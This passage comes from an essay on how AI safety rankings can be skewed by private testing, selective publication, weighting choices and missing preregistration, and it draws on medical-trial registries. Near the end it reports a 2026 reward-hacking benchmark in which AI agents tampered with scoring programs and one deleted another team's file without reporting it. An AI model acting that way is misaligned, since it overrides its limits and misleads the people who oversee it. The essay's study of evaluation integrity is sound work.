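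The other complaint was about the removal of models. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in pairings, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Removing a model can change the order of those that remain. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of questions gradually changed, dropping one halfway through produced a different ranking of the four. The ratings link models through shared opponents, so old results against a retired model still count even though visitors now ask different questions.

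Both sides had something to gain. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, and the project grew out of their complaint that the site was showing a Cohere model too rarely. Another author was at the Allen Institute, whose models were among those shown least. Arena was defending its own product. The study discloses Cohere's part in it, and Arena's rules confirm the central fact that developers could test privately and withdraw.

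Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and publish a limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena did neither, but it now keeps a public list of retired models and can't stop testing a public model once the test has begun. If it tested a model anonymously, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena had originally promised this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel.

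### The best of ten in a safety test

Suppose Developer A has ten versions of Model A, and attacks succeed on exactly 10% of requests to each. An evaluator privately tests each version on its own random sample of 200 requests, and the developer chooses which score to publish. Each score has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true rate, so if the developer chooses the lowest, the published score will be near 7%.

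Model B has a true rate of 8%, and its developer submits it once. If Developer A also had only one try, Model A would get the better score about 22% of the time. With ten tries, it gets the better score about 65% of the time, although every version of Model A is less safe than Model B. A larger test would considerably reduce this advantage. With 2,000 requests per version, the best of the ten scores would average 9%.

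The versions could also differ in quality. If their true rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best score will be about 5.5%, and the version with that score will have a true rate of about 7.9%. About half of the apparent gain is then real, if the developer releases that version.

Arena's best defence, that new votes average out the luck in a score, fails for a fixed attack set because part of the luck comes from which requests are in the set. A version that does unusually well on 200 particular requests will probably do well on them again, so repeating the test reproduces the error. The evaluator has to retest the chosen version on new requests and should publish only that second score. If the attack set is public, the developer doesn't need private access to the evaluator, because it can run the requests on a hundred versions itself and submit the one that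 scores best.

The model that comes first in an ordinary ranking also tends to have benefited from this kind of luck. If ten developers each submit one model and all ten have a true rate of 10%, the leader's expected score is again about 7%, because sorting the table selects the luckiest result. An evaluator should therefore retest the top few models on new requests before announcing a winner.

There is no public evidence that a developer has used best-of-many selection in a safety ranking, but it would leave very little trace. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection had results from only one party, so there is rarely a second score for comparison. More encouragingly, developers were seldom the only party reporting on safety benchmarks (0.8%, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of AI agents).

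### Antidepressant trials that went missing

Medical researchers have measured how much leaving trial results unpublished can distort what people believe. American law requires drug companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their later-stage trials before the agency approves a drug, so researchers can compare the FDA's complete files with the results published in medical journals.

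*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's assessments of 74 trials of 12 drugs with what journals published about them. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's assessment. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

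The missing trials made the drugs look 32% more effective overall, but for a ranking, the variation between drugs is more important. The exaggeration ranged from 11% for one drug to 69% for another. If both drugs had a true effect of 0.30 standard deviations, their published effects would be about 0.33 and 0.51. The second would look far better because more of its failures were missing.

The researchers could not tell whether companies had held back the failed trials or journals had rejected them. Likewise, the developer of an AI model may suppress a bad result, and an evaluator may never write up a dull one, such as a finding that six models are equally safe.

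Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% in the earlier comparison). They exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. Between the two groups of drugs, journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law made companies report results. These rules may explain the improvement, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample.

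Selective publication was still severe for vilazodone, one of the four drugs. It had two positive trials and five negative ones, and journals published only the two positive ones.

No institution has a complete record of AI safety tests, so nobody can calculate what share of them goes unpublished. But the antidepressant trials show that published results can give a badly wrong overall picture even when every one of them is real.

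### Other ways to influence what appears

**Preview and veto.** Letting developers read a draft is useful because they may notice that the evaluator used the wrong settings. Letting them block publication biases the published scores. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of requests to Model A, an evaluator tests it on 200 requests, and the developer blocks any score above 20%. Over many such tests, the average published score will be about 17.7%, while equally safe models from developers without a veto will average 20%.

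Even a preview without a veto gives the developer time to patch the model and then call the result out of date. Evaluators should therefore give every developer the same number of days, accept only factual corrections, and publish any reply beside the score. Settling these terms before a developer asks for an exception also helps. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published principles that build on AEF-1 and says it follows them in every assessment.

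The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes practices at the leading companies that belong to it. It says that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times, and to the depth, most likely to produce meaningful results. That is reasonable for a company that wants to find faults in its own model, but in a ranking it would let each company choose when and how thoroughly its model is tested.

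A contract can give the developer control over confidential information, as METR's agreement with Anthropic did. Terms of service can also restrict publication, even if the developer never reviews a draft. If Developer A's terms forbid customers from sending harmful requests or publishing comparisons, and Developer B's allow both, a cautious evaluator may leave out Developer A's model or test it less thoroughly. The evaluator can limit the damage by listing every model it tested or tried to test, with a note such as "result withheld under contract" beside any missing result.

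A developer that controls when its scores are published can release a good one on launch day, when journalists are writing about the model, and a bad one three months later. Many more people will see the good score, even though both are public. Singh and colleagues describe a Google model taking first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model taking it on November 20, and another Google model taking it back a day later. They suspect that this pace was possible only because the companies were testing several versions at once. Fixed publication dates give developers less opportunity to time their results for attention.

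Leaving out tests can make one model look better than another when the two are equal. Suppose an evaluator runs eight tests of 200 requests each on two models that both have a true rate of 20%. If the evaluator publishes only the five tests on which Model A did best relative to Model B, Model A will lead by about 2.2 points on average. An evaluator might do this unintentionally by dropping three tests that "didn't work", because a test seems more likely to have gone wrong when its result is surprising.

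Some companies that rank models keep the questions and answers secret, which prevents developers from training on them but also hides any bias. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about companies that rank models and also sell training data to the developers. They simulated two such companies, one staffed by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each wrote training answers for its own copy of a Mistral model, then judged both copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o rated the copies about equal, preferring its own on 407 questions and the other on 396, while Claude preferred its own on 489 and the other on 314.

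The simulation used AI models in place of human experts, and better training answers could explain part of the Claude copy's lead. The gap between the two judges is harder to dismiss because they compared the same answers. Maini was also affiliated with DatologyAI, which works on training data and so has some interest in how people see its competitors.

### Weights between harms

Most rankings combine several kinds of harm into one score, which requires giving each kind of harm a weight. The example below compares two models under two weightings that an evaluator could easily defend.

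| | Model A | Model B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help with fraud | 20% | 8% | B |
| Harmful help with weapons | 4% | 10% | A |
| Score with equal weights | 12% | 9% | B |
| Score with 80% on weapons, 20% on fraud | 7.2% | 9.6% | A |

Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate, while a heavier weight on weapons reflects how many people an attack could kill. The choice depends on how bad one thinks each harm is, so more data can't settle it. If *w* is the weight on weapons, Model A scores 20 − 16*w* and Model B scores 8 + 2*w*, so their order changes when *w* is two-thirds. Publishing this crossover point is more useful than defending a single set of weights. Someone who thinks weapons should count for half can see that Model B wins, and that it would lose only if the weight rose above two-thirds.

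Averaging over all requests also weights each topic by its number of requests. If a test has 150 requests about fraud and 50 about weapons, fraud gets three-quarters of the weight, perhaps only because fraud requests were easier to write.

Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids comparing percentages across very different tests, but it makes the order depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose Model A beats Model B on two kinds of harm and loses on a third. With only these two models, A has the better average rank (1.33 against 1.67). Developer B then enters two more models, which rank below both A and B on the first two harms and between them on the third. Model A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while Model B's are 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 1.67. Model B moves into first place, although neither model's answers have changed.

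### Missing results and ties

Sometimes an evaluator can't test a model on every kind of harm, for example because the developer blocked the account. Suppose Models A and B both give harmful help on 30% of requests about fraud, 15% about hacking and 3% about weapons, for an average of 16%. If the fraud results for Model A are missing and the evaluator averages the rest, Model A scores 9% and appears much safer than Model B.

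The evaluator can compare the two models on only the harms for which both have results, or show the range of averages that the missing result allows. Model A's average would be 6% if it never helped with fraud and 39% if it always did, so the evaluator can't give it a fair overall rank. A developer should not be able to improve its model's rank by blocking testing on the model's weakest subject.

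Close scores raise a similar problem, because a sorted table puts models in order even when the data don't support that order. Suppose five models each face 300 requests and score 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 15%, with lower scores being better. Their 95% intervals run from about 1.8% to 6.2% for the first model, 5.8% to 12.2% for the fourth and 11% to 19% for the fifth. Chatbot Arena ranks a model at one plus the number of better-scoring models whose intervals don't overlap with its own. By that rule, the first four models would share first place and the model with 15% would rank fourth.

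This rule is cautious, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a difference between the models, as it would for the models at 4% and 9%. But five models make ten pairs, and if all five were equally safe, testing every pair at the usual 95% level would produce at least one false difference more than a quarter of the time. After a standard correction for this, the direct tests give the same ranks in the example as Arena's rule.

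Evaluators can also calculate an interval for each rank. They draw a new set of 300 requests at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and rank the models on it. After doing this a few thousand times, they report the range that covers 95% of each model's ranks. They should score every model on the same redrawn requests, which cancels out much of the chance variation in difficulty. A test of this size can support a result such as "between first and fourth", but not an exact rank such as "second". Like the margin of error on a score, the interval covers only random error.

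### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused everything would come first on attack success rate, though no developer would sell it. A developer could still improve its model's score by making it refuse every question that mentions chemicals, including those from students and pharmacists. An evaluator therefore has to test harmless requests as well.

Suppose Model A gives harmful help on 2% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, while Model B gives harmful help on 6% and refuses 5%. If both kinds of error count equally, Model B ranks higher, with an average error of 5.5% against 16%. Model A ranks higher only if each percentage point of harmful help counts more than 6.25 times as much as a point of needless refusal.

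Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so the ratio is not as low as it may sound to anyone worried about weapons. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million requests Model A gives harmful help 20 times and Model B 60 times. Model A also refuses about 250,000 more harmless requests, or some 6,200 for each harmful answer it prevents. Few people would accept that trade to stop a slightly better scam email, but many would accept it to prevent real help with a biological weapon. Whoever builds a combined index has to decide which trades are worth making, and that decision will usually be hidden in a formula.

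Publishing the two rates side by side is clearer. An evaluator who needs a single ranking could set a limit in advance, such as refusing no more than 10% of harmless requests, and rank only the models that meet it. However, this limit would include a model that refuses 9.9% and exclude one that refuses 10.1%, even though the difference could easily be due to chance. The evaluator should treat models close to the limit as undecided but still show them in the table.

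The choice of harmless requests can favour a developer just as the choice of attacks can. Almost any model will answer a request for a soup recipe, so a set of easy questions would show no difference between a careful model and an overcautious one. Useful requests, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, resemble harmful ones but have an ordinary purpose. Developers disagree about these cases. Before testing, the evaluator should write down why each request is harmless, and keep some requests secret so that developers can't train on them.

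## Registering the comparison before testing

If evaluators record their attempt counts, judges and weights before testing, with a date that outsiders can check, they remove most of the temptation to pick ones that suit the scores. This is called preregistration, and a public, dated list of such plans is a registry. Medicine adopted both to address problems like the unpublished antidepressant trials, and its experience shows where they work and fail.

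### How registration became compulsory

To register a trial, researchers fill in a public form before the first patient joins. They state which treatments they will compare, in whom, and how many patients they need. They also name a primary outcome, the one result they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Later, anyone can compare the published paper with the form, or notice that no paper appeared.

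The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers had to use it. In 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published *Clinical Trial Registration*. In it, 11 journals announced that they would not consider any trial that started enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, unless it had been registered by the time enrolment began. The editors could not legally require registration, but researchers badly wanted to publish in their journals. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the rule, 22,714 a month after it took effect, and over 40,000 by April 2007.

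Journals can refuse papers, but they can't make researchers write them. In 2007, the US Congress passed a law requiring researchers to register most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase and to report the results, whether or not a journal wants the paper. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, they must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, when they take the last measurement of the primary outcome.

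### Results before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the most quoted evidence that registration matters. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

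The likely reason is that researchers who haven't named a primary outcome can measure many things and feature whichever looks best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, several of them might have presented that measure as the main result.

Still, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some alternatives, such as a change in placebo use (60% of early trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo). But they note that fewer new heart drugs were being approved by then, and better routine care may have left less for a new drug to improve.

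Kaplan and Irvin's tables also show that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of these must have registered after they had started, which is a much weaker safeguard than registering before enrolling the first patient. Registration probably contributed to the drop from 57% to 8%, but the whole drop should not be attributed to it.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind approved neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 law. The share of trials that were registered rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results on ClinicalTrials.gov from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result were either unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. After the law, one of six was. This is another before-and-after comparison, and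 six trials are very few, but the change in reporting is too large to be luck.

### Switched outcomes and missing results

A registered plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that requires researchers to disclose any changes to their planned outcomes, but 58 of the 67 trials broke it. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new.

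Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, which both belonged to the group that had made registration compulsory ten years earlier, rejected every letter they received.

COMPare counted departures from the plan but did not measure how many made a treatment look better. Some were surely harmless, but readers could not tell which because the papers hardly ever mentioned them. Results posted on the registry can also differ from the published ones. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one such discrepancy in 74% of late-stage trials from leading journals.

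Many clinical trials don't report their results, even when the law requires it. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) followed the first 4,209 trials that came due under the 2007 law's detailed rules, which took effect only in 2017. Of these trials, 40.9% had reported results on time and 63.8% had reported them at all. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and hospitals had. Trials run by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reporting on time.

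More recent figures are only a little better. The FDA said in April 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The law allows fines of around $10,000 a day. Yet the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists only eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. The notices do seem to get attention, since six of the eight entries show a response letter.

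Registration worked best when researchers wanted something from whoever was checking, such as journal publication or drug approval, and worked badly when it relied on fines that were never imposed. But a gatekeeper may check that a registration exists without checking whether researchers followed it, as happened at journals.

AI rankings have no such gatekeeper yet, but buyers, governments and news outlets could decline to rely on unregistered comparisons. A ranking's sponsor could also hold back part of the fee until the evaluator has posted every registered result. A sponsor that is itself a developer might prefer to hide a bad result, so in that case a third party should hold the money.

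### A model protocol for two developers

The protocol below is for an invented comparison of Models A and B. The details would vary, but an evaluator should be able to fill in every row before sending the first request.

| Item | What the evaluator registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | An amateur with ten attempts gets harmful help from Models A and B at different rates. The smallest gap that matters is 3% against 6%. |
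| Attacks | 750 unrelated requests, 250 each on fraud, hacking and weapons. Testers develop the attacks on models outside the comparison. No developer sees them. |
| Effort | Ten attempts per request on each model, with the same attack program and limits. |
| Versions | The newest public release from each developer on March 1, through an ordinary paid account, with default settings and all safeguards on. Testing of both models runs from March 3 to 14. |
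| Judge | Three AI judges from different developers. Two people who don't know the model read every marked answer and a random 5% of the rest, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Main outcome | The share of the 750 requests on which at least one answer gave harmful help, according to the human readers. |
| Analysis | The difference between the models, with a 95% interval that allows for both having faced the same requests. If the interval includes zero, the result is a tie. Cut connections count as failed attacks. |
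| Secondary results | Each kind of harm separately, and the rate after one attempt. These can't change the order. |
| Stopping rule | Testing ends after all 750 requests. Nobody sees scores by model before then. If either model changes midway, the evaluator reports the partial results and starts again with new requests. |
| Conflicts | Income, gifts, shares and recent or prospective jobs involving either developer. |
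| Publication | Full results within 60 days, whoever wins. Each developer has ten working days to correct facts and can't block publication. |
| Changes | Each one carries a date, a reason and a note of whether anyone had seen scores. |

The stopping rule prevents a common error. If two models are equally safe, a test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If an evaluator checks the scores after every 150 requests, up to five times, and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%.

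When reporting results, the evaluator should claim no more than the plan supports, which rules out a headline calling one model "the safest AI." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a sentence template for studies of how AI affects people. Adapted to this comparison, it might read: "On requests about fraud, hacking and weapons, sent through a paid account between March 3 and 14, Model A gave harmful help within ten attempts on 3 percentage points fewer requests than Model B (95% interval 1 to 5)."

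A registered plan can still be unfair. The developer in the earlier example, which announced in advance that a gap of under 10 points would count as "no less safe", could have honestly registered that margin. Evaluators should therefore publish the plan two weeks before testing and invite both developers to object to the settings, the margin and the choice of harms, because objections raised before testing are more credible than complaints from the developer that loses.

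### How many requests the test needs

The sample size follows from the smallest gap worth detecting. Power is the chance that the test will find a gap of that size if it exists, and 80% is a common target. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent requests per model. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 3% against 6%, this is 7.85 × 0.0855 / 0.0009, or about 750.

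| True rates | Requests per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |

Sending the same requests to both models reduces the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both models fail on 2% of requests, only Model A fails on another 1%, and only Model B fails on another 4%. The failure rates are still 3% and 6%, but about 435 shared requests are now enough. The protocol keeps 750 because nobody knows the overlap in advance.

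The requests need to be independent. A model that answers one version of a request will probably answer the others, so if the correlation between versions is 0.3, 750 requests made by rewording each of 75 requests ten ways carry about as much information as 200 unrelated ones. Judging errors also increase the number of requests needed. With a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as successes, and no human readers to correct it, the same comparison would take about 1,250 requests per model.

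An evaluator who can run only 200 requests can still do the comparison, but should register that the test could miss a doubling of the rate from 3% to 6%. Otherwise people will read "no significant difference" as proof that the models are equally safe.

### Sealing the attack set

The public plan can't include the attacks, but a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, lets an evaluator commit to a file without showing it. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches.

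The evaluator could use one as follows:

1. Put the requests, the attacks and the criteria for a harmful answer into one file, with a long random number at the end. Without that number, a developer could guess the contents of a short file and test the guess by hashing it.
2. Post the hash in the registry, where the evaluator can't change the date.
3. Give a copy of the file to a trusted holder with no stake in the result, who confirms that it matches the hash.
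4. After the test, let the holder compare the file with the full logs and report any request that is missing, extra or altered.

The evaluator can let outsiders check a sample by adding a separate random number to each request, hashing each result, and registering all the hashes. Revealing 20 requests with their numbers then proves that those 20 were in the sealed set without disclosing the other 730.

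Government institutes are the obvious choice to hold unpublished test data. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, says that keeping such data suits impartial third parties, including members of the international network of these institutes. It also lists developers among the parties that could securely receive jailbreak methods. For a ranking, developers should receive those methods only after testing ends.

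A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show whether the attack set is biased or whether a developer has already seen it. It also doesn't show that the evaluator used the file, which is why the holder needs the logs.

Registration would also leave two kinds of cheating possible. An evaluator could register ten sealed sets and later reveal only the one that gave the result it wanted. Or it could test the models privately in January, register a set that suits Model A in February and pretend to run the comparison for the first time in March. Requiring a published outcome for every registered set would address the first. For the second, the holder could ask for the evaluator's billing records from each developer, which would show thousands of requests in January. Those records might miss the private tests, though, since the evaluator could have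 used another account.

### A registry of AI evaluations

The journal editors' conditions for an acceptable trial registry would also work well for AI safety comparisons. The registry had to be free to read, electronically searchable, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a nonprofit, with some way of checking the entries. The editors also did not count a trial as registered if its entry had blank or uninformative fields.

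For each comparison, the registry would need to hold:

- a permanent number, the protocol, and the hash and holder of any sealed material;
- one organisation with the duty to publish, along with everyone who pays or supplies access;
- the models, or a rule for choosing them;
- planned dates and a log of changes;
- the current status, which could be planned, running, finished, abandoned or overdue;
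- the results, or the reason for withholding them and the name of whoever asked for that.

The status line matters most because it reveals unpublished comparisons. If Developer A hires five evaluators and announces only the result that puts its model 7 points ahead, the other four entries will be publicly marked as overdue. Registration wouldn't help if Developer A had read the evaluators' earlier work and hired only the one whose methods suited its model.

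Some governments already keep registries of AI systems, though not of tests. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes one in New York City for algorithms that public agencies use, and one in China to which providers of certain algorithms must submit basic details and a self-assessment. Neither is designed to show who tested a system without publishing the result.

It is harder to decide who should run the registry. A government institute has staff and authority, but CAISI compares models itself and has a national interest in the results. The AI Evaluator Forum knows the work best, but it would have to police its own members. A university or nonprofit that publishes no rankings seems the best choice, perhaps with the international network setting the required fields. In medicine, the World Health Organization similarly sets criteria for registries around the world and combines their entries.

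Whoever runs a registry has to pay for checking published results against the registered plans. COMPare's reviewers needed between one and seven hours per trial. At seven hours each, 100 AI comparisons a year would take 700 hours, less than half of one person's working year. Evaluators can start before a dedicated registry exists, because general research platforms such as AsPredicted and OSF already accept dated plans.

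### Existing schemes and preregistered AI studies

Most existing schemes deal with what to report after a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological risks, goes further. At minimum, a report must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. The *Evaluation Cards* project of Reuel and colleagues has a place for preregistration in its framework but leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol that covers both registration and reporting, so it comes closest to what a ranking needs.

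Few evaluators seem to register anything yet. According to *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding proposal for a hash-based system, the preregistration field in *Evaluation Cards* was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The proposer has a product to promote, and the cards draw on published documents that may not mention a registration, so some benchmarks may have been preregistered, though probably not many.

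The international network's July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, calls preregistration best practice in its glossary and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before work on the model begins. The definition doesn't mention a public record, so an evaluator could follow it without publishing anything.

A few AI studies are preregistered, though none of those described here ranks developers' models by safety. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that comparison measured capability.

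*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses the risk that researchers who use a language model to label data will adjust the prompt until they get the answer they want. Ordinary registration can't prevent this, because researchers can try everything on an available model before registering. The paper therefore proposes registering the analysis and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

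To test the idea, the researchers built two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model had to pick which of two days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, and it should have picked the second day about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 models and recorded which combinations gave a false result. On March 25, 2026, they registered the whole procedure, including a rule for which future models would count. Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify. Seven combinations had given a false result on the model before it, and six of those did not give one on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the study, about 73% of the false results did not carry over to the next model.

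Chance explains part of this. In the diary task, a false result meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time over 100 pairs. An unbiased model would do that by luck about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of lucky results would not recur on the next model anyway. That makes the finding less striking as a fact about prompts, but an evaluator has just as much reason to guard against luck.

Two other studies registered plans but did not fully follow them. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) planned not to examine any results until sixty training runs had finished, but its software evaluated each run as it ended, so people saw outcomes early. They also later had to correct a denominator from 1,224 to 2,448. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how rankings shift with the choice of evaluation method, logged 147 changes to its plan. Both studies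 disclosed all this. Without a registered plan, outsiders would not have known there was anything to disclose, although most people will not read through a log of 147 changes.

### Objections to registering

Skilled red teamers follow hunches and think of new attacks after the test script is written. That is a good reason to leave part of the test unscripted and label its results as exploratory. Suppose a tester finds on the third day that Model B is vulnerable to a new kind of attack. The evaluator should tell both developers after testing ends, or immediately if the danger is serious, and describe the finding beside the ranking. The finding shouldn't change the order, because nobody has searched Model A equally hard for weaknesses. The evaluator can register a test of the new attack on both models for the next round.

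The international network's guidance similarly suggests that, when preparing a test, evaluators adjust prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the items and keep the rest for the final run. They can then experiment without contaminating the reported score.

Attackers also adapt, so the evaluator can't list every message in advance, but it can register the rule for adapting. For an automated attacker, this means the exact program, its starting attacks, how many messages it may send, whether it receives the judge's verdicts and when it stops. The plan should also fix the random seeds, since otherwise the evaluator could rerun the program until it produced a result the evaluator liked. For human testers, the rule is equal hours on each model and random assignment of testers to models. Both models then face the same procedure, even if the attacks on Model A and Model B have no words in common.

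Because new models appear so often, an evaluator can register one standing protocol instead of a plan for each model. The protocol applies to every later release that meets its conditions. Thomas and colleagues recommend conditions precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new model qualifies, with a rule for when a developer launches a new model family. Their template also discards any model that produces too many invalid outputs. This would be dangerous in a safety test, where invalid outputs may result from filters cutting the connection. Each round of testing also needs freshly sealed requests, chosen by the same method.

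The hardest objection is that notice helps developers prepare. Drug companies similarly complained that registration would reveal their plans to competitors. The journal editors answered that greater public confidence would make up for the lost secrecy, and the companies registered despite their complaints. In AI, the risk is that a developer tightens its filters for the two weeks of the test and relaxes them afterwards. If it instead gets better at blocking fraud and stays better, the ranking has made its customers safer.

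To catch a temporary change, the evaluator can announce only the quarter in which testing will happen, then repeat the test later without notice. The repeat needs many requests. If Model A's rate was 3% during the test and went back to 6% afterwards, 200 requests in each test would reveal the change only about 30% of the time.

An evaluator who still worries that developers will prepare for the test can seal the entire plan, publish its hash and release the text when testing ends. But developers then can't object to unfair settings until it is too late to change them. That drawback seems too serious for a routine ranking, where sealing only the attack set and keeping the dates vague gives most of the same protection.

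## Checking two rankings published in 2026

Anyone who wants to rely on a published ranking can go through the evaluator's choices one at a time and look for what the evaluator has disclosed about each. Six questions cover most of them:

1. Ties: who paid, and what business does the evaluator do with the developers?
2. Attacks: where did the test items come from, who saw them early, and did every model face the same effort?
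3. Versions: which release did the evaluator test, with which settings and safeguards?
4. Judge: who or what marked the answers, and how often was it wrong about each model?
5. Publication: could the evaluator have left results out, and did developers see a draft?
6. Advance plan: did the evaluator fix the method before seeing any scores?

When outsiders can't answer a question about a ranking, they can reasonably ask which model the missing information could favour, but the gap isn't evidence that the evaluator favoured anyone.

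### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two benchmarks measure how well safeguards against chemical and biological misuse withstand jailbreaks. Others cover flattery of users, manipulative design, and hidden instructions that hijack agents. Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 with Nvidia, according to its press release, which IT Business Net published in 2026 as *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*.

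News outlets mostly reported on the reward-hacking test, which measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report this. A model's score is its average cheating rate over the 25 scenarios.

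InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Three other OpenAI models followed, then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 with 4.1% each. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The table applies the six questions to the tracker's front page and press release. Gray Swan also publishes a methodology and an independence policy, which may answer some of the questions in the third column.

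| Question | Disclosed | To establish | Possible effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Private tests for developers, the Nvidia partnership, a credit to Meta | What Nvidia and Meta contributed | Favours customers and partners |
| Attacks | Private items, which Gray Swan's researchers write | Who else has seen them | Favours anyone who has |
| Versions | Model names and dates | Full identifiers, settings, system prompts | Either way |
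| Judge | A rate for each model | Who or what marks the runs, and its error rates | Favours models whose cheating the judge misses |
| Publication | A promise to publish every result, a changelog, a way to report errors | Why some models have more results than others | Favours models with no result on their weak subjects |
| Advance plan | Gray Swan runs each new release on its benchmarks | Whether a dated protocol exists | Either way |

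### Gray Swan's ties

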